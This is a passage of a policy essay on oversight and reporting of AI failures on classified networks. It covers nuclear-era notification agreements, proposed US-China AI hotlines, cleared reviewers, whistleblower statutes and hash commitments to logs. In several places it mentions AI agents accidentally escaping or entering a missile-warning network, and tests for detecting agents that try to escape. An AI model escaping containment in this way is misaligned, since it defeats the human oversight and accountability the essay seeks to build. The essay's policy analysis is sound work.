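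The main weakness in copying these rules is that no such court exists for AI. Under the existing rules, a judge writes down what an agency did before officials redact anything. After an AI failure on a classified network, the only account may come from the people responsible for the network, who could define "incident" so narrowly that their yearly total is zero. An agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence and the necessary clearances, could write the account instead. Inspectors general are less independent than judges, since a president can remove them, but using them would be better than having no independent account.

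An adversary could learn from even a published total that American systems are unreliable. Combining the figures from all agencies and publishing only the sum, a year later, would remove most of that risk.

### The agreement of 1971

Fifteen years before the treaty that followed Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of some nuclear incidents. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the agreement arose from fear that a "technical malfunction or human failure, a misinterpreted incident or unauthorized action" might start a nuclear war. FAS reports that negotiators drafted it during talks on limiting strategic weapons, while another group worked on an agreement to improve the hotline between the two capitals. Both agreements took effect when they were signed on 30 September 1971.

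Each side must notify the other:

- immediately, of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation;
- immediately, if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications;
- in advance, of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

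The agreement requires immediate notice only if an event could create a risk of nuclear war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that avoids misunderstanding, and may inform the other or ask it for information. Urgent messages go over the hotline. FAS's *Accidents Measures Agreement* notes that the agreement has no end date and that the parties agreed to consult each other about problems. The agreement does not provide for inspections, penalties or public reports.

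Under the agreement, the responsible government decides for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to require notification. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into them by mistake. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to President Carter about the danger. Washington could argue that it had nothing to report because its computers had not really detected any objects, and the agreement gave Brezhnev no way to settle the point.

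The bargain was still sensible, because a warning disclosed almost nothing about how a missile or radar worked, and the side giving it benefited at once from making the other less likely to shoot. An AI accident creates the same incentive if a rival could mistake it for an attack. Examples include the theft of the shipping line's files and an agent accidentally entering a missile-warning network. The 1971 wording on interference might already cover the second case, though only between Washington and Moscow. A failure that stays inside an American laboratory gives the government no such reason to tell anyone, so it would probably go unreported under this model.

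### Hotlines for AI

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the alert channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. Leaving them out was wise, because a government might otherwise withhold a warning to gain something in a trade dispute. The two countries' leaders have since agreed to the channel in principle. But according to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, or a common understanding of how to respond, either country could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

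Scholars had proposed a military version shortly before. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes papers from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated hotline on which one military could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He worries that one country's defensive AI might react to suspicious activity, and that the other's might treat the reaction as an attack before any person understood what had happened. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals.

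A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Jiang's plan, as reported, does not address this problem.

Pre-written messages might help governments report incidents without revealing technical secrets. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. They are open day and night and exchange short, formatted notices required by arms treaties. If leaders had approved the form beforehand, a duty officer could send or acknowledge such a notice without composing a diplomatic position. Al-Sayed adds that designing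 the forms would make the United States and China think through technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

Her main objection is harder to answer. The nuclear centres work because governments report on their own weapons, whereas private companies run frontier AI. Washington can't warn Beijing of an accident that a company hasn't noticed or hasn't reported, and some of this year's break-ins came to light only when companies reported themselves. She concludes that a channel is pointless without regulation of the companies. I think that is overstated, because Washington could still have used one to explain the attack on Hugging Face if the victim had been Chinese. But a government can share only what it knows about, so a channel's value depends on domestic reporting laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover few kinds of incident.

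A hostile state could also abuse the channel by attacking deliberately and then blaming a runaway agent. It would have to give details, though, and the victim could compare them with its own logs. The excuse would become less believable each time the state used it.

A wider agreement looks unlikely for now. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

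### Reviewers and legislators with access to secrets

Outsiders with security clearances can examine a classified failure and publish only their conclusions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, which the government had defended as vital. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Readers could understand this finding without secret details.

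Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a related approach for AI in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Energy Department would run mandatory tests of advanced models, including classified tests, help independent third parties assess models, and report to Congress. The bill has not become law. The White House's September agreement with the AI laboratories provides for outside auditors, but it is unclear from the public description whether they may examine classified work.

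Reviewers who depend on the government for access may be reluctant to embarrass it, and the government can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, which left it without a quorum. Fixed terms and a right to publish an unclassified summary would help, but only if courts enforced them. Each reviewer is also another person who could leak, though a handful would add little risk to a programme that already employs hundreds.

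Congress could require the Defense Department to report serious AI failures to the armed services committees by extending an existing rule. The department must already notify those committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but an AI agent's accidental escape would not clearly count as an operation.

Agencies sometimes tell committees too little, and committees sometimes leak. The Constitution protects members from prosecution if they reveal in debates or hearings what they heard in a closed session, though their colleagues may discipline them. This gives the public a last resort for learning about an incident, but the remarks would be as hard to check as Senator Warner's about Mythos.

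### Staff who know about a classified failure

An engineer who sees a dangerous fault on a classified network can't lawfully report it to a newspaper. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence staff and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. Urgent concerns include serious deficiencies in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Staff can also contact the committees directly if they follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

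Officials can obstruct this route by disputing whether a complaint meets the legal definition of an "urgent concern." In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition, and the committees received it about three weeks late. A law for AI could prevent this by having the inspector general send complaints directly to Congress.

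Many of the people likely to notice a fault work for AI companies on ordinary defence contracts, outside the intelligence agencies. Another statute bars defence contractors from punishing staff who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but it does not give them any new right to disclose classified information. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report such dangers to the government or to Congress, but neither chamber had passed it by the end of that year. The bill deals with retaliation by employers, but a worker who reports a danger could also lose their security clearance and, as a result, their career.

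Easier reporting is at least as likely to reduce leaks as to cause the increase that security officials fear, because someone who can safely reach a cleared investigator has less reason to call a journalist.

### Sharing between government testing bodies

Governments' AI institutes could exchange findings that are too dangerous to publish. In November 2024, the United States launched what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Britain, Japan, the European Union and others. Members have agreed to cooperate on testing and have tested models together, which gives them a practical basis for sharing warnings. But no public rule requires any member to tell the others about an incident.

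China was not a founding member. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that the United States and China might start cooperating through limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could get in the way. Test methods for detecting agents that try to escape would be a good candidate for such an exchange, because each country wants the other's agents contained and neither would have to show the other a model.

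An institute can still share only what its government allows, and each additional government that receives a warning gives spies another place to steal it. The members could share the most sensitive findings only with those whose systems are affected, and tell the others only that a problem exists. A member that receives a finding can sometimes confirm it by running the same test.

### Checking that a report is complete

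None of these arrangements proves that a government or company has reported everything. Cryptography can partly help. A developer can run its logs through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and deposit the string with a regulator or even a rival state. The string reveals nothing useful about the logs, but changing a single character in the logs would produce a different string. Inspectors who saw the logs years later could therefore tell whether anyone had altered them since the deposit.

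The method can't show that the developer deposited every log, or that the logs recorded everything that happened. Developers could make omissions easier to notice by depositing a string every day, whether or not anything had gone wrong, because a missing day would need explaining. Records held by someone else, such as the cloud company that supplies the computers, would be a stronger check, but this would still fail if a government had ordered both companies to keep quiet.
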